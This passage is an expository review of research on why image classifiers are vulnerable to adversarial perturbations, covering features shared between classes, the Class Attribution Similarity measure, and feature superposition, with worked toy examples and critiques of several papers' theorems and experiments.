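A robust classifier can exist without being learnable from the available data. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves this for a family of artificial problems. The label always equals the sign of one coordinate, so a linear classifier on this coordinate is perfectly accurate. The label is also a function of the signs of other coordinates, and a small perturbation cannot flip those signs, so a perfectly robust classifier exists too. But that function differs from problem to problem, and any learning algorithm has an average robust accuracy below 51%.

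Trained image networks also seem to depend on directions in input space that are useful but fragile. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, found that adding a faint diamond pattern to almost any CIFAR-10 image made a network classify it as a frog. The network relied heavily on such directions to tell classes apart, so suppressing its response to them also lowered its accuracy.

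Yang and colleagues attributed much of the remaining difficulty to poor generalization to new images. After adversarial training on CIFAR-10, one network kept about 93% accuracy under ten-step PGD on training images but only 43.5% on test images. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, narrowed this gap. It raised a TRADES network's test accuracy under attack from 48.6% to 52.3%, but it didn't improve the adversarially trained network's accuracy, which was 43.1% with dropout. For the usual benchmarks and perturbation budgets, then, overlap in the data does not explain why networks are fragile.

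### Features that several classes need

Separation losses are meant to make the features of different classes as distinct as possible, but some features that classes share are useful. Wheels help distinguish automobiles and trucks from frogs, though not from each other. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, argue that adversarially trained networks become less robust when they stop using such features.

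Class Attribution Similarity (CAS) measures how much classes share features. An image's attribution vector contains each of its features multiplied by that feature's weight for the image's true class. These products add up to the logit, apart from the constant. The vectors are averaged over the attacked test images of each class, and CAS is the sum of all positive cosines between the averages of different classes. It counts each pair of classes twice, so its maximum for ten classes is 90.

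Suppose the features are wheels, a car roof and a cargo bed. If the attribution vectors are $(2, 2, 0)$ for automobiles and $(2, 0, 2)$ for trucks, the cosine between them is 0.5. If the network does not use wheels, the vectors are $(0, 2, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 2)$, and the cosine is zero.

The table gives CAS and robust accuracy for CIFAR-10 networks during adversarial training. "Best" is the epoch with the highest robust accuracy on test images.

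| Training budget | CAS, epoch 10 | CAS, best | CAS, last | Robust accuracy, epoch 10 | Robust accuracy, best | Robust accuracy, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 16.7 | 25.6 | 9.0 | 36.9% | 47.8% | 42.5% |
| 12/255 | 15.6 | 18.9 | 8.7 | 29.8% | 38.7% | 34.1% |
| 16/255 | 14.4 | 17.5 | 8.4 | 23.8% | 31.3% | 28.1% |

In every row, both measures rise and then fall. Wei and colleagues suggest that a wheel on an automobile also raises the logit for "truck", which adds to the training loss. Once the loss is low, the network can reduce it further by relying on features that only automobiles have, but it then fails on test images where an attack hides those features. To support this, they trained a network partly on another network's output probabilities, which can give an automobile some probability of being a truck. The CAS of the network they trained hardly fell late in training.

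This evidence is correlational and inconsistent. At 8/255, the last network has about half the CAS of the network at epoch 10 but is more robust. An overfitting network changes in many ways at once, and no experiment in the paper varies only the amount of sharing.

Wei and colleagues also analyze a theoretical model in which each of three classes has one feature of its own and shares one with each of the other two. A feature that is present has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and an attacker can change every feature by $\epsilon$. The classifier puts weight $w_1$ on each class's own feature and $w_2$ on the shared ones. They prove that adversarial training sets $w_2$ to zero once $\epsilon$ passes a threshold, and that raising $w_2$ as far as $w_1$ always makes the true class more likely to score higher than a wrong class under attack. Together, the theorems seem to show that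 adversarial training discards features that would have helped.

But the second theorem, as printed, considers one wrong class at a time, and a robust classifier has to beat both. The feature that class 1 shares with class 3 helps only against class 2, and the one it shares with class 2 helps only against class 3, so the weaker of the two decides the outcome. With $\mu = \sigma = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.3$, raising $w_2$ from zero to $w_1$ increases the chance of beating one given class from 66% to 71%, but lowers the chance of beating both from 66% to 57%. The threshold at which training drops the shared features works out at

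$$\epsilon_0 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu - \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}}\right)$$

which is also exactly where a small weight on them starts to reduce robust accuracy. In this model, training therefore drops the shared features only when a little of them would do harm. The wheels may still matter in real networks, but the theorems don't establish it.

### Sharing and wide spacing are compatible

Two classes can share a feature and still be far apart. Suppose the first coordinate represents wheels, and the centres are $(1, 1)$ for automobiles and $(1, -1)$ for trucks. Both classes have wheels, but their centres are at right angles, as far apart as Xu and colleagues' fixed centres.

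CAS doesn't measure distance between classes. Suppose every feature vector sits at its class centre and the final layer's weight vectors equal the centres. With Ali and colleagues' centres, each class has its own single feature, so the attribution vectors don't overlap and CAS is zero. Xu and colleagues' centres for three classes are $(1,1,1,1)$, $(-1,1,-1,1)$ and $(-1,-1,1,1)$. Squaring each coordinate gives the attribution vector $(1,1,1,1)$ for every class, so all the cosines are 1 and CAS is at its maximum. Yet both sets of centres are orthogonal, so if all the centres have the same length, the distances between them are the same in both sets.

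Equal spacing discards the similarity between automobiles and trucks, but the results for adversarial training with a separation term show no clear harm from this. Adv-DPNP had nearly the widest possible angles between its centres and was about as robust as TRADES. A better test of whether sharing features matters would be to measure CAS in such a network and vary it while keeping the angles fixed.

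### More features than dimensions

Classes may also share directions because the network has more features to represent than dimensions. A layer with $m$ dimensions has at most $m$ perpendicular directions, but it can represent more than $m$ features if their directions overlap. This is called superposition, and it works best when few features are present at once.

The smallest interesting case is three features in two dimensions, with directions 120° apart, like the simplex centres for three classes:

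$$v_1 = (1, 0), \quad v_2 = (-0.5, 0.87), \quad v_3 = (-0.5, -0.87)$$

If the features are present in amounts $a_1, a_2, a_3$, the layer holds $h = a_1v_1 + a_2v_2 + a_3v_3$. Reading feature $j$ back along its own direction gives

$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\, v_j^\top v_i$$

The sum is the interference. Here every inner product between different directions is −0.5, so if only the first feature is present, with $a_1 = 1$, the three readouts are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU removes the two false values because they are negative. If the second and third features are both present with value 1, their readouts are only 0.5 each.

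An attacker can use combinations of features that rarely occur naturally. Raising $a_1$ by 0.1 and lowering $a_2$ and $a_3$ by 0.1 each raises the first readout by 0.2, twice as much as it would with perpendicular directions. But the interference doesn't affect a classifier that only picks the largest of the three readouts. The gap between the first two readouts is $1.5(a_1 - a_2)$, so $a_3$ cancels and the readouts are always in the same order as the features.

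With a fourth feature, the classifier no longer always picks the largest one. Let $v_1$ and $v_2$ be perpendicular, with $v_3 = -v_1$ and $v_4 = -v_2$. The first readout is now $a_1 - a_3$ and the second is $a_2 - a_4$. With amounts of 0.6, 0.5, 0 and 0, the classifier correctly picks the first feature. Raising $a_3$ from 0 to 0.11 lowers the first readout to 0.49, so the classifier picks the second feature even though the first is still the largest.

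### What the experiments on superposition found

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained small linear networks on essentially this task. Each input contains evidence for $k$ classes, the correct label is the class with the most evidence, and the hidden layer has only $m$ dimensions. If $W_e$ maps inputs to the hidden layer and $w_s$ and $w_t$ are the final weight vectors of the true class and the attacker's target, the most effective $\ell_2$ perturbation is

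$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_t - w_s)$$

PGD found nearly the same perturbations as the formula, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. This agreement alone doesn't show that superposition is responsible, because the formula holds for any linear network. The stronger evidence comes from varying the number of dimensions relative to the number of classes. None of 1,000 attacks succeeded when the two were equal, and robust accuracy fell as the number of classes rose with the number of dimensions fixed.

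This result is cleaner than it could be with photographs because the task has a labelling rule, and no such rule is available for images. An attack counted as a success only if it changed the network's answer without changing the correct answer. A sufficiently wide network can compute the rule exactly, which leaves no errors for an attacker to find.

The researchers also trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, with a narrow layer before the final one. They used the final weight vectors to predict how an attack would affect the logits of classes other than the true class and the target. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between prediction and measurement was 0.89 when the narrow layer had 2 dimensions and 0.16 when it had 10. Some correlation is expected because both quantities depend on the same weight vectors. More importantly, the correlation concerns which classes an attack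 affects, not how large the attack has to be. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), reports that the robust accuracy of these transformers was low and roughly the same at every width, so widening the layer reduced the interference without making the networks much harder to fool.

Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but say they haven't shown it to be necessary. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) go further and seriously consider that it may be the main cause. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. The rarer the features were in the training data, the more of them a network stored, and the more an attack increased its reconstruction error. Adversarial training reduced the number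 of features the networks stored.

In one marked exception, vulnerability dipped when the features were arranged in antipodal pairs, where two features point in opposite directions, as in the four-feature example. Such a pair can still cause errors, as that example shows, but each feature interferes only with its opposite. Adversarially trained networks were also often more robust than their number of stored features would predict. The number of features per dimension is therefore not enough to predict vulnerability, even in these small models. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that the pattern of interference matters as well as its amount.

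Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition directly in real networks, so they trained sparse autoencoders on several versions of a ResNet-18. These autoencoders try to break a layer's activity down into a few features at a time. They reconstructed the activity of the more robust versions more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that other differences between the networks could affect this measure. They also describe work by Bereska and colleagues (2025), who used a different count and found that the effective number of features can rise as a network becomes more robust.

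### Overlapping directions and overlapping classes

Overlap between feature directions is different from either kind of overlap between classes. In the example with three features at 120°, the directions overlap but the classes remain perfectly distinguishable. A classifier can also be vulnerable without superposition in its final feature space. For the two-by-two line images, the pixel-adding classifier of Fawzi and colleagues can be rewritten with two features, $S - 1.8$ and $2.2 - S$, where $S$ is the sum of the pixels and the larger feature decides the label. Vertical images then have features $(0.4, 0)$ and horizontal ones $(0, 0.4)$, so the two directions are perpendicular, but the classifier is as easy to fool as before because the weakness lies in how it computes the features from the pixels.

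A feature space can have enough room to keep classes well separated even when there are more classes than features. A ResNet-18 for ImageNet has 1,000 classes and 512 features before the final layer. Placing two class centres in opposite directions along each of 500 perpendicular axes would keep every two centres at least 90° apart. Lack of room is a more serious problem in earlier layers, where a network stores many other features whose number and directions are unknown.

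Shi and colleagues consider it an open question whether reducing the overlap between feature directions at a fixed width can improve robustness while preserving accuracy. The clearest experiment, by Stevinson and colleagues, removed the overlap by adding dimensions, which also gave the network more capacity. A decisive test would have to keep the width constant, measure the overlap in each network directly and attack those same networks.
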